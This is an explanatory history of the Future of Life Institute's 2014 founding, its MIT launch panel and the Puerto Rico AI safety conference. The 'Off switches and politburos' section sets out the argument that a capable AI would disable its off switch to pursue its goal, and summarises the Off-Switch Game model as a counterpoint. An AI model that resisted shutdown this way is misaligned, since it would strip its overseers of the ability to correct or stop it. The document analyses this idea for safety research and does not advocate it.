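# The founding of the Future of Life Institute and its 2014 launch at MIT

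## How five founders came to start an institute in spring 2014

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, above all advanced artificial intelligence. Five people started it in the Boston area in the spring of 2014: the cosmologist Max Tegmark, the programmer Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and two graduate students, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. They launched it publicly on 24 May 2014 with a panel discussion at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

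FLI is best known today for its March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI systems, but it began much smaller. According to the tax data in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, the founders spent $22,410 in 2014 and paid no salaries. Yet in the first days of January 2015 they brought leading AI researchers together in Puerto Rico to discuss safety, and a $10 million research grant from Elon Musk followed. The people the founders already knew explain a good part of how they achieved this with so little money.

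### The field they joined

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. The second category includes futures where people survive but can never recover, such as an inescapable worldwide tyranny. A disaster that kills millions but leaves survivors able to rebuild is not an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to establish the term. The University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* describes his subject as threats to the quality of our future life and to "our having any future life at all".

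The terms "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" also come up constantly in FLI's early material. Human-level AI, now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence far exceeds people across most of those tasks. In 2014 both looked remote. In a 2025 interview with the podcast AXRP, Aguirre remembered the whole subject as "pleasantly abstract" at the time. He recalled that AI was "just starting to work a little bit" and that AGI seemed decades away, or centuries in some people's opinion.

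Three organisations already worked on the risks from advanced AI, and FLI's founders would call them sister organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, had narrowed its work in 2013 to technical research, mostly mathematical questions about how to build a very capable machine that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford was Bostrom's group, and it studied the philosophy and strategy of existential risk more broadly. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out later in 2014. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, was the newest of the three, launched in 2013 according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Tallinn was one of its founders.

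There was one group in California and two in England, but the East Coast of the United States had nothing comparable, even though Harvard and MIT were there. Krakovna said the idea behind FLI was to create a hub on the East Coast.

### Five people and how they met

None of the five was an established AI researcher. Tegmark was a physics professor at MIT with a popular book, *Our Mathematical Universe*, just out. Aguirre taught physics at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype, the internet telephone service, and had become a philanthropist. An older version of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* lists Krakovna as a Harvard graduate student and a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark, as a graduate student at Boston University. (Later versions give Krakovna's job at the AI company DeepMind,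 which can leave the impression that a DeepMind scientist helped to found FLI. That job came afterwards, by way of people Krakovna met at the Puerto Rico conference.)

Tallinn had been working to reduce existential risk the longest of the five. Tallinn became involved through the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and for years the most insistent voice on the dangers of superintelligence. After reading it, Tallinn arranged to meet Yudkowsky, and the two talked for four hours. Tallinn then donated to MIRI. By May 2014, when Tegmark (2014) introduced the speakers in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, Tallinn was supporting numerous research organisations that worked to reduce existential risk. Because the field was so small, this brought Tallinn close to many of the people in it.

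Tegmark and Aguirre, the two physicists among the founders, ran the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds research on basic questions in physics. They worked with Tallinn on one of its conferences in 2011, so three of the five founders had already worked together three years before FLI existed.

The fullest account of what came next is CFAR (2017), a set of case studies by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. CFAR grew out of the online "rationality" community that had formed around Yudkowsky's essays. Tallinn, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark all attended its March 2013 workshop. CFAR reports that by then those three and Aguirre wanted to do more about existential risk but had not decided what.

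Krakovna was the link to Boston. She attended an early version of the workshop in the summer of 2011, moved to Boston that autumn for her doctorate, and became involved with the local rationalists. In 2013 several of them rented a house together, which they named Citadel. They used it to practise reasoning techniques, put up visitors and argue about the largest problems facing humanity. Krakovna first met Tallinn and Tegmark when they visited the house in the autumn of 2013. According to CFAR, the meeting "helped crystallize" the plan for an organisation in which idealistic volunteers would contribute ideas and do much of the work.

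CFAR published these case studies to show its own impact, so they should be read with some caution. Tegmark called CFAR "instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute", and Krakovna guessed that FLI would probably have taken a different form without the rationality community. But she also thought that some of the founders would most likely have started a project on existential risk anyway. That seems right, since four of the five were already looking for a project before they found the volunteers. Boston changed the kind of organisation they could build and how cheaply they could build it.

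Cambridge listed FLI among the organisations that CSER had influenced as they were starting up, in a submission to the REF, the British government's assessment of university research. Universities write these submissions to score well on impact, but some influence is hard to doubt because Tallinn was a founder of both organisations and Tegmark was an adviser to CSER.

People at MIRI liked to tell another story about how the institute began. During the tour for *Our Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark visited MIRI. Tegmark said he was thinking of spending more time on existential risk and asked how he could help. The host later joked about not having known that one could ask for a new organisation with an advisory board of famous people. The host no longer remembered the actual request, only that it had been much more modest.

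The host was probably Luke Muehlhauser, though the evidence falls short of proof. The person who told the story in June 2014 spoke as someone Tegmark would naturally ask such a question, and thanked the founders for their work "over there on the East Coast". Muehlhauser (2014) signed *MIRI’s June 2014 Newsletter* as executive director, and the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's New Executive Director* (2015) thanked "Luke" for three years as head of MIRI, a period that includes the tour. The visit cannot have been the origin of the idea, since the book appeared only in January 2014 and the founders had been exploring possibilities since 2013. But it does show that Tegmark had spare time and was looking for a way to use it. Krakovna, who named Tegmark as the driving force, said less kindly that once the book was finished, he did not want to give the extra hours back to his graduate students.

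### The op-ed of April 2014

FLI's name reached a wide public before the institute had held a public event. In April 2014 Stephen Hawking, Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek published an opinion piece in the Huffington Post, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014). Russell is co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Wilczek shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in physics. The four timed the piece for the opening weekend of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind is uploaded to a computer. Many readers came across the piece in the London newspaper The Independent, which reprinted it as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with Hawking's name at the front of the headline.

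The four begin by acknowledging that the film makes it tempting to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction, but they call doing so "potentially our worst mistake in history". They argue that self-driving cars, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri are early symptoms of an arms race in information technology. They discuss the benefits first, reasoning that human intelligence produced everything civilisation has to offer, so more intelligence could plausibly help to end war, disease and poverty.

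They then list the dangers from nearest to most distant. Weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision come first, followed by economic upheaval, for which they cite Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book *The Second Machine Age*. Superintelligence is the furthest off. They argue that no law of physics prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does, and that a machine better than people at designing machines could repeatedly improve its own design. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process, now called an intelligence explosion, in 1965. They write that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all".

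The best-remembered passage compares AI to an advanced alien civilisation that has announced it will arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on and wait, yet the four say this is roughly how the world is treating AI.

The argument from physics establishes that superintelligence is possible, but not how likely it is or when it might arrive. The alien comparison assumes an answer to both, since the aliens have announced that they are coming and roughly when. A reader in 2014 who thought human-level AI was centuries away could accept every step about physics and still be unconcerned. The argument about neglect is stronger. It requires only that there was a modest chance of an enormous outcome and that hardly anyone was working on it, and the second premise was plainly true.

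The authors mentioned FLI to make that point about neglect. They wrote that little serious research went on outside CSER, FHI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, which the original called "small non-profit institutes"; the Independent's version drops "small". FLI had not yet produced any research, but it was listed beside a group that had been working in Oxford since 2005. The Independent's note on the authors gives Tegmark's chair at MIT and the title of his book, but leaves out that he was a founder of FLI. It also omits that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board, as the University of Cambridge (2014) reported on 6 May. None of this weakens the argument, but readers had no way to tell that the piece was partly an advertisement.

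The op-ed also partly anticipated the launch, where Wilczek discussed autonomous weapons, McAfee the economy and Tallinn the long-term prospects of AI. The op-ed had covered the same three topics in the same order, from the nearest in time to the most distant.

The piece spread widely because of Hawking's name, but it is unclear whether it moved readers. In May 2014 The Atlantic ran an article on these warnings, centred on an interview with Tegmark about the thinking behind FLI, and said that few people cared.

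### Money, volunteers and famous names

The seed money came from Tallinn and Matt Wage, a young trader who had gone into finance to give away much of his pay. The founders reported $201,329 in revenue for 2014, all from contributions, and ended the year with $178,919 unspent. Tegmark served as president, Chita-Tegmark as treasurer, Krakovna as secretary, and Aguirre and Tallinn as directors.

Some weeks before the launch, a group met at Tegmark's house. Meetings like this, where local scientists, students and rationalists suggested projects, became FLI's usual way of working. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers, who did all the work unpaid. Some came from the Boston rationality community, with Citadel as their base, and others from the universities and from effective altruism groups, whose members try to do the most good with their time and money. Supporters elsewhere helped design the website.

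Tegmark recruited the advisory board. By June it included Hawking, Russell and the Harvard geneticist George Church, along with two actors, Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman. When Krakovna announced the institute online that month, one of the first questions was how they had got Freeman and Alda. No full explanation survives, though Freeman had a part in *Transcendence* and Alda had long presented science on television. The scientists' involvement is easier to explain. Hawking and Russell had just signed an op-ed with Tegmark and already advised CSER. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) introduces Church as a "CSER advisor" too. Wilczek was a colleague in Tegmark's department. Several of these people had lent their names to the subject before, so Tegmark did not have to persuade strangers that it was respectable.

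Krakovna insisted that the board was there for more than prestige. Members who lived nearby came to the meetings, and some of the others took part in projects remotely.

FLI was a charity separate from MIT and filed its own tax returns. Friends of the new institute still tended to describe it as "at MIT", as the Future of Humanity Institute did in its notice of the launch. Tegmark worked at MIT, and the launch was held in a lecture hall there.

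### March or May?

Sources disagree about when the institute was founded. CFAR and Wikipedia give March 2014. The institute's own timeline, *Our history*, puts the founding in May, together with the launch event, and Krakovna's announcement in June also gave May.

The two sources for the March date may not be independent. Wikipedia now cites CFAR's case studies for it, but Wikipedia gave the date for years before anyone consulted that page for the footnote, so it is unclear which relied on the other. CFAR at least had access to the founders, and it quotes or paraphrases two of them.

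May, however, cannot literally be the founding date. A blog reposted the op-ed by Hawking and his three co-writers on 22 April 2014, and its closing passage in the Huffington Post, which Eugene Wei copied out in his blog post *We should take Skynet seriously*, already names the Future of Life Institute. By then the founders had a name and were confident enough of the project to print it beside the names of its counterparts at Oxford and Cambridge. In the launch notice, Tegmark wrote more carefully that FLI "was officially launched" on 24 May, which leaves room for an earlier start.

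The tax data do not settle the founding date. The first return covers all of 2014, and ProPublica's summary of it gives no date of incorporation. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* links the founding to a "first informal gathering of board members and volunteers" and does not mention the MIT event. If that gathering took place in March, the March and May dates are consistent, because the founders began to meet as an institute in March and launched it publicly in May. This is the most likely reading, but the evidence firmly establishes only that FLI existed, at least as a name and a plan, by 22 April.

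## The launch panel at MIT on 24 May 2014

The founders held the launch at seven in the evening on the Saturday of Memorial Day weekend, in 10-250, a large auditorium under MIT's Great Dome. One of the panellists, the geneticist Ting Wu, directed the genetics education project pgEd, whose calendar entry, *The Future of Technology* (2014), allotted two hours for the event. Tegmark later posted a video, a transcript and photographs.

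### The opening speeches

Susan Hockfield, a neuroscientist who had been MIT's president until 2012, gave an upbeat welcome. Tegmark then showed a slide with the faces of Justin Bieber, the pop singer, and Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer.

Arkhipov was aboard a submarine near Cuba on 27 October 1962, during the missile crisis, when American ships dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. The captain had no contact with Moscow and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. By the usual account, Arkhipov refused to agree and talked him out of it. Tegmark's point was that far more people know of Bieber than of the man who may have prevented a nuclear war. The comparison quickly explained why someone might start an institute for neglected dangers. In 2017, FLI gave its first Future of Life Award, worth $50,000, to Arkhipov's family.

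The other founders explained the new organization's purpose. Its mission statement, which CSER quoted a week later, combines safeguarding life with "developing optimistic visions of the future", and Hockfield's cheerfulness suited the second aim.

### The five talks

Alan Alda moderated, and each of the five panellists had a topic.

George Church's first subject was biological safeguards. Church works in synthetic biology, where researchers redesign living things by rewriting their DNA. They can, for instance, alter a bacterium so that it needs a nutrient not found in nature and starves if it escapes from the laboratory. Church's own group reported bacteria of this kind in *Nature* in January 2015. Such a safeguard works even when someone in the laboratory is careless, but the organism's maker has to choose to include it, so it offers good protection against accidents and very little against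 a deliberate attack.

Church also proposed biological intelligence as a rival to silicon. If biologists can improve brains, computers will have to surpass more than the present human brain, which most people who discuss superintelligence treat as a fixed standard. Brains have a large advantage in energy use, since they run on roughly 20 watts, but they are slow to improve. A change to human genes takes about twenty years to produce an adult with a better brain, while a programmer can copy an improved program in minutes. Church's idea therefore helps most if human-level AI is a long way off, as most people assumed in 2014.

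Wu talked about public understanding of personal genetics, the reading of an individual's DNA to learn about health, ancestry or inherited traits. In 2014 these tests were becoming cheap enough for ordinary people to buy. Six months before the launch, American regulators had ordered the testing company 23andMe to stop marketing its health reports. A 2008 American law barred health insurers and most employers from using genetic results against people, but it did not cover life insurance, and a buyer who didn't know this could find out only after taking a test. None of these issues threatened human survival, and Wu's talk was the furthest from what FLI later became known for.

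Andrew McAfee spoke about automation and the middle class. In *The Second Machine Age*, he and Erik Brynjolfsson had called the wealth that digital technology creates its "bounty" and the widening gap between winners and losers its "spread". Their explanation for the gap starts with routine work, which computers do well because programmers can write the routines down. Clerks, bookkeepers and factory workers do this kind of work, and their jobs had supported much of the middle class. A country can therefore grow richer while the typical household gains very little, and the technology itself doesn't guarantee that the gains will be widely shared.

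Frank Wilczek discussed military AI by way of *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy about nuclear war. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine to deter attacks. It goes off automatically if anyone attacks, and nobody can turn it off, even after an American general goes mad and orders an attack. Tegmark's slide had shown the opposite case, a weapon that was not fired because a person aboard objected. Wilczek also warned of fleets of cheap drones, and thought the world needed international standards for autonomous weapons. Only a few states can afford nuclear arms, and their rarity has made them easier to count and control, whereas small drones are closer in price to consumer electronics.

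Jaan Tallinn had the longest-range topic, superintelligence, and built the case on the intelligence explosion, which the April op-ed had also invoked. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes only a few steps:

- Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
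- Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- So an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could design one better still.

I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. If the first redesign raises a machine's ability by 10 points and each later one brings half the gain of the one before, the total approaches 20 points but never passes it. If every redesign brings as much as the last, ability keeps climbing, and if the smarter machines also work faster, it climbs at an increasing rate. Good's argument doesn't establish which of these is true, because that depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out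 and how much of the work has to wait for new chips or slow experiments. The argument does show that there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level, and Tallinn needed little more than that.

Tallinn's second point was that "please be nice" is not a specification. A programmer has to turn a wish into something a machine can act on, and much of the wish can get lost in the process. Tallinn gave the example of a thermostat, one of the simplest devices that pursue a goal. A thermostat beside a fireplace will shut off the heating while the rest of the house gets cold, even though it is working correctly. The owner wanted a comfortable house but could only specify the temperature at one spot on the wall. The owner can notice the problem and move the thermostat, but a very capable machine might not leave an opportunity for such a correction.

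Developers now give AI models instructions in ordinary English, including some that amount to "please be nice", and the models mostly interpret them correctly. The difficulty has shifted from stating the instructions to training a system that follows them, even in situations its developers never tested.

### Off switches and politburos

The panel argued about whether a machine smarter than people would leave its off switch alone, since the obvious reply to Tallinn is that people could turn the machine off. The standard reason for doubt is that a machine cannot achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, while it is off. A machine that plans ahead and understands what the switch does therefore has a reason to disable it, even without malice or fear of death. This reasoning does not apply to a thermostat, which neither plans ahead nor understands what a switch does.

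Church preferred to rely on altruism. Wu asked who would decide.

Later theory suggests that Church's preference and the off switch are more compatible than they might seem. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, including FLI adviser Stuart Russell, models a robot that aims to satisfy one person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. If an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot lets the person decide, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, which raises the average to 6. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain of what the person wants, and it weakens if the person makes bad decisions.

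The robot in this model is already altruistic, in Church's sense or a similar one, and altruism is the hard part to build. The model also includes only one person, so Wu's question doesn't arise. With several billion people who disagree, someone has to control the switch, and someone has to decide what altruism requires. Neither Good's argument nor the Berkeley model helps with these problems.

McAfee also objected to central control of innovation, warning against a "technology politburo", after the small committees that ran communist states. A committee that decides which inventions may go ahead will know less than the many people working on them, and the firms and officials with most to lose from change will try to control it. This is a good argument against general licensing of new ideas, but a weaker one against rules for a specific danger, such as Wilczek's standards for weapons. In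 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them widely, and the ban did not hold back laser research.

### Chicken Little and the audience

Alda then asked the panellists how they differed from Chicken Little, the hen in the folk tale who feels an acorn land on her head and tells everyone that the sky is falling.

The panellists answered sceptics by appealing to argument, insurance and evidence. The first reply was that sceptics should find the faulty step in the argument instead of judging the people who are worried. That is fair, but an argument whose steps all look sound can still mislead when nobody can test its premises, and in 2014 nobody could test Tallinn's. The comparison with insurance partly avoids this problem, because precautions can make sense even when the danger is unlikely, just as people insure houses they don't expect to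 burn down. But the same reasoning would justify insuring against any imaginable catastrophe, so people need evidence to choose between them. The panellists had very different amounts of it. McAfee could point to wages and jobs, and Wilczek to drones already in service, while the case for superintelligence rested on a trend in computing and an argument from 1965.

The best argument for Tallinn's side in 2014 was that the precautions cost little. They consisted of a few small institutes, and volunteers did most of the work at FLI. A sceptic who gave the danger a one-in-a-thousand chance could have thought the expense reasonable and still objected to anything that slowed useful research.

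Members of the audience asked whether humanity should continue at all, and whether sentient machines would have rights. Both questions went to things the evening had taken for granted. FLI's purpose assumes that human survival is worth a great deal, and someone who thinks that better successors could replace people may not agree. The question about rights makes the off switch harder as well. If a machine can suffer or has an interest in going on, then switching it off is no longer purely a safety measure, and Wu's question about who decides has another party to consider. FLI has not dropped the subject: in June 2026 it published an essay called *Should AIs be people too?*

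AI took up a good part of the evening, but far from all of it. Of the five panellists, only Wilczek and Tallinn had AI as their advertised topic. CSER listed the topics discussed as personal genetics, AI and how scientists can advocate for safe technological progress, in that order. Readers of that summary would have taken FLI for an institute concerned with powerful technology in general. The debate focused more on AI than the programme did, since the arguments about off switches and sentient machines were both about AI.

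### Three claims, twelve years later

McAfee's worry about jobs can now be tested against detailed data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), by McAfee's co-author Brynjolfsson with Chandar and Chen, used American payroll records up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs linked to AI. However, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

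Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among new graduates in national survey data for the summer of 2026. Both findings can be true, because a graduate who misses out on a programming job and takes a different one is not unemployed. McAfee was right to expect the harm to fall unevenly, but the decline so far is among people starting their careers, a much narrower group than the middle class.

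Governments have made almost no progress on the international standards Wilczek called for. They held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in the same month as the launch, and they were still talking there in November 2026. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The talks take place under a weapons convention with 128 member states, any one of which can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that delegates weakened the text through the last night. By half past three in the morning, they had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" because Russia would not accept the stronger word, and had removed a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The states set themselves a deadline of 2028.

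Tegmark, still campaigning on Wilczek's theme, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The weapons have arrived more slowly than the warning about drone fleets might suggest. Activists told ABC News that drones able to choose and strike targets on their own had been used in a few conflicts, but not widely. Wilczek identified the right problem early, and there is still some time to act on it.

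As a test case, Tallinn brought up Google's promise to set up an ethics board, which was part of its deal to buy the AI company DeepMind four months earlier. Tallinn had been an early investor in DeepMind. Google never published the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not check what, if anything, the board did. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* recounts that a separate outside council, which Google announced in 2019, lasted one week and ended after protests over some of its members. DeepMind did create an internal review committee, which Schuett credits with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

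An internal committee can do useful work, but it answers to the company it reviews. The same difficulty came up again in August 2026. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some people inside the company feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. The promised board did not become the visible check on DeepMind that some in the 2014 audience might have expected.

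## What the institute first set out to do, May 2014 to January 2015

The institute's first mission statement named no specific technology, which suited the mix of subjects on stage at MIT. In the version CSER reported on 31 May 2014, the founders wanted "to catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and promised "optimistic visions of the future", in which people would choose their own direction as new technologies arrived.

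Safeguarding life meant preventing catastrophes, which the three sister organisations were already working on. The optimistic half of the mission was more unusual, but it fits the definition of existential risk, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Anyone trying to prevent that loss needs some idea of what the potential is. The optimism was also good diplomacy, since people who build a technology are more likely to join an institute that wants it to go well than one that only warns against it.

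In practice the founders worked much more on safeguarding. Their clearest early project on the optimistic side was an essay contest, run with the Foundational Questions Institute, on how humanity should steer the future. The *November 2014 Newsletter* (Galef, 2014) announced the winners. According to the Future of Life Institute's timeline, its Futures program, which works on good outcomes from AI, began only in January 2024.

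### A broad remit, mostly spent on AI

FLI's remit came to cover AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, but the founders gave AI most of their attention from early on. According to the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), FLI's website listed human-level AI as the institute's primary focus at the time.

Biology was the institute's second priority, far behind AI. Galef's newsletter relayed news from FHI colleagues who had attended a biosecurity meeting in London. About 12 American projects had stopped after the White House paused gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. One of the major groups studying H5N1 bird flu had still not vaccinated its own researchers against it. But when someone asked Krakovna in June 2014 which organisation would best use a donation to reduce the risks from artificial biology, she had a long list of candidates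 and could not single one out, whereas for AI there were already three organisations to point to.

*2015*, Conn's (2015) review of the year for FLI's newsletter, dates the effort to draw public attention to biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change to October 2015, when the institute relaunched its website. In FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Tegmark still called the work on nuclear weapons and biotechnology "first explorations". Of the $2.9 million FLI spent in 2015, 89% went to grants for AI research. That share somewhat overstates FLI's focus on AI, because most of the money came from Elon Musk, who had given it for that purpose.

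### Volunteers and an idea bank

Krakovna announced the institute on 14 June 2014 on LessWrong, the main online forum of the rationality community. She said that, besides the general brainstorming meetings, smaller groups of volunteers met to work on projects. These ranged from improving Wikipedia's coverage of existential risk to bringing AI researchers together to develop safety guidelines and make AI safety more mainstream.

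People elsewhere could send suggestions for projects, talks or research questions to what Krakovna called an "idea bank". She warned that the group could act on only a fraction of them, but wanted a large pool to choose from. When a reader noticed that the website's "Get Involved" page listed only donations, Krakovna had volunteering added.

Relying on volunteers was cheap and worked well for small jobs, such as improving a Wikipedia article, which one person can do in an evening. Persuading a scientific field to take up a new problem takes much longer. For that, FLI depended on a few volunteers with unusual stamina, and an institute can't count on finding many of them. One, Richard Mallah, attended nearly a dozen AI conferences and workshops in 2015 while working full-time at the software company Cambridge Semantics.

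### "How would you differentiate yourself?"

That was one of the first questions under Krakovna's post, and a fair one, since her post had called FLI a sister organisation to three others. She answered by pointing to a document that MIRI had published three days earlier.

MIRI, based in Berkeley, said in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) that it would reduce its public outreach and leave most of it to FHI, CSER, FLI and Stuart Russell. It would concentrate on technical research into "Friendly AI", its term for AI that stays safe and useful to people however capable it becomes. FHI would handle most questions of strategy, with help from CSER and FLI "if they hire researchers". Krakovna described FLI's role as mainly outreach. It would do less research than FHI or CSER, but it had volunteers and academic contacts, and it was close enough to Harvard and MIT to involve their researchers directly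 in its brainstorming and decisions.

MIRI divided the work this way for a practical reason. It had heard that AI researchers were starting to accept that the problem was important and to ask what they and their students could do about it. Outreach had created a demand for research problems, and MIRI wanted to meet it. The plan was generous in crediting FLI, along with FHI and CSER, with "substantial public outreach success" only 18 days after FLI's launch, when it had little to show beyond an op-ed, a panel and an impressive board. MIRI admitted in its *2014 review* (2015) that the division had been less tidy in practice, since FHI had done some technical research and MIRI some outreach.

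One LessWrong reader, who disliked the arrangement, concluded that FLI promoted the other organisations' conclusions and did no research itself. The reader thought four such closely connected groups ought to have some debate between them. Krakovna asked what they might be expected to disagree about. The reader didn't know, but doubted that intelligent people who looked into AI risk would all reach MIRI's conclusions, and asked whether FLI would work with people who disagreed with MIRI on important points.

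Krakovna seems not to have replied to that question, which was the best in the thread. Tallinn had helped found two of the four organisations and donated to a third, and several scientists advised both CSER and FLI. If these people shared a mistake, outsiders could easily take it for the independent conclusion of four institutions.

Another reader thought MIRI's line of research was narrow and urged FLI to pursue others as well. Krakovna replied that a young organisation should not limit its scope too early, and that FLI was interested in strategic questions that would complement MIRI's technical work. FLI's volunteers did make a start, and in a later survey of research questions the institute thanked Mallah, Jim Babcock, János Kramár and others for their lists of possible projects. But these were lists rather than results, so the reader who said FLI did no research was more or less right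 in 2014.

Someone also asked why Morgan Freeman was on a "scientific" advisory board. Another reader guessed there was only one board and that all but two of its members were scientists. Krakovna answered that Freeman was an experienced science communicator who could advise on outreach. That is a reasonable case for making him an adviser, though it doesn't explain the board's name. On how FLI had recruited Freeman and Alda, she said both cared about science and the future, and Tegmark already had connections with them.

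### From the press to Puerto Rico

Public interest in AI risk grew quickly that autumn. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out in Britain in July and in the United States in September (Chen, 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). By November Galef could point readers to articles in the Financial Times and The New York Times. The Financial Times article discussed organisations like FLI, but Musk, Hawking and Bostrom drew the attention. All three advised FLI but did not owe their fame to it.

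The founders' idea of gathering AI researchers for a conference appears to predate this publicity. Krakovna's list of projects in June already included bringing AI researchers together. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), FLI had been planning the meeting for at least six months, which puts the start no later than early July. The press coverage may have made it easier to get people to come.

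The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place in San Juan on 2–5 January 2015. Its purpose was to identify research that could increase the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. FLI counted 79 participants. Tallinn paid for the whole event, and CSER helped to organise it.

The choice of organising committee and the privacy rules probably mattered a great deal. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific organising committee had eleven members, and Tegmark was the only FLI founder among them. The others included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Researchers who might have ignored an invitation from Tegmark, a cosmologist, were therefore invited by leaders of their own field. The organisers also kept journalists out and promised not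 to share anyone's statements without permission, so sceptics could take the subject seriously for a weekend without the press reporting it.

The programme covered economics, law, the prospects for human-level AI and the intelligence explosion. Biotechnology and nuclear weapons had no sessions of their own.

### What the open letter settled

On 11 January FLI published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with a longer document setting out research priorities. The letter calls for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. Thousands of people signed later.

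The letter repeats the op-ed's argument about the benefits of greater intelligence but omits its analogy of approaching aliens and does not mention superintelligence or extinction. The longer document discusses superintelligence as one research topic among many.

Conn wrote that essentially everyone at the conference had signed by the end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for years, signed. So did Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had helped write the letter. Selman told Popular Science that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us" and that the letter was partly meant to calm the press. The signatures are therefore evidence of wide agreement that safety research was worth doing, but very little evidence of how dangerous the signatories thought AI would become. That agreement was still an achievement in a field where, by Conn's account, relatively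 few researchers had been thinking about safety. It also answered the question from June, since FLI would work with people who disagreed with MIRI and had put one of them on its organising committee.

Popular Science complained that CNET and the BBC had turned a mild letter into a warning about killer machines. The coverage also alarmed Krakovna, because she had wanted to show that AI researchers were "responsible people". Then, on 15 January, Musk announced a $10 million gift for research on keeping AI beneficial, and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might never recover. Popular Science added an update admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

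Musk gave the letter as his reason for the gift. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the announcement, which Siegel (2015) reproduced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. The gift was about fifty times what FLI had raised in all of 2014. The institute still described itself as "volunteer-run", as The Christian Science Monitor noted in *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015).

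With the gift, FLI began funding research, as it had promised in its mission statement with the words "catalyze and support". Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 FLI announced 37 grants worth about $7 million. The list partly supports the worry about a small circle. The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a research centre under Bostrom, and the two largest ordinary project grants went to Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi. Both were on FLI's advisory board, but they were also among the most prominent researchers in the field, and many of the other winners were university computer scientists with no obvious tie to FLI.

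### First staff and a funder's doubts

The best outside assessment of these early years comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker created by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. It was not a detached observer, since it added $1,186,000 to Musk's money for the 2015 grants and FLI staff reviewed its write-ups before publication. But it sent people to the meeting where the panel chose the winners, and concluded that the panel had chosen them for their quality, without unduly favouring either established academics or the existing safety community.

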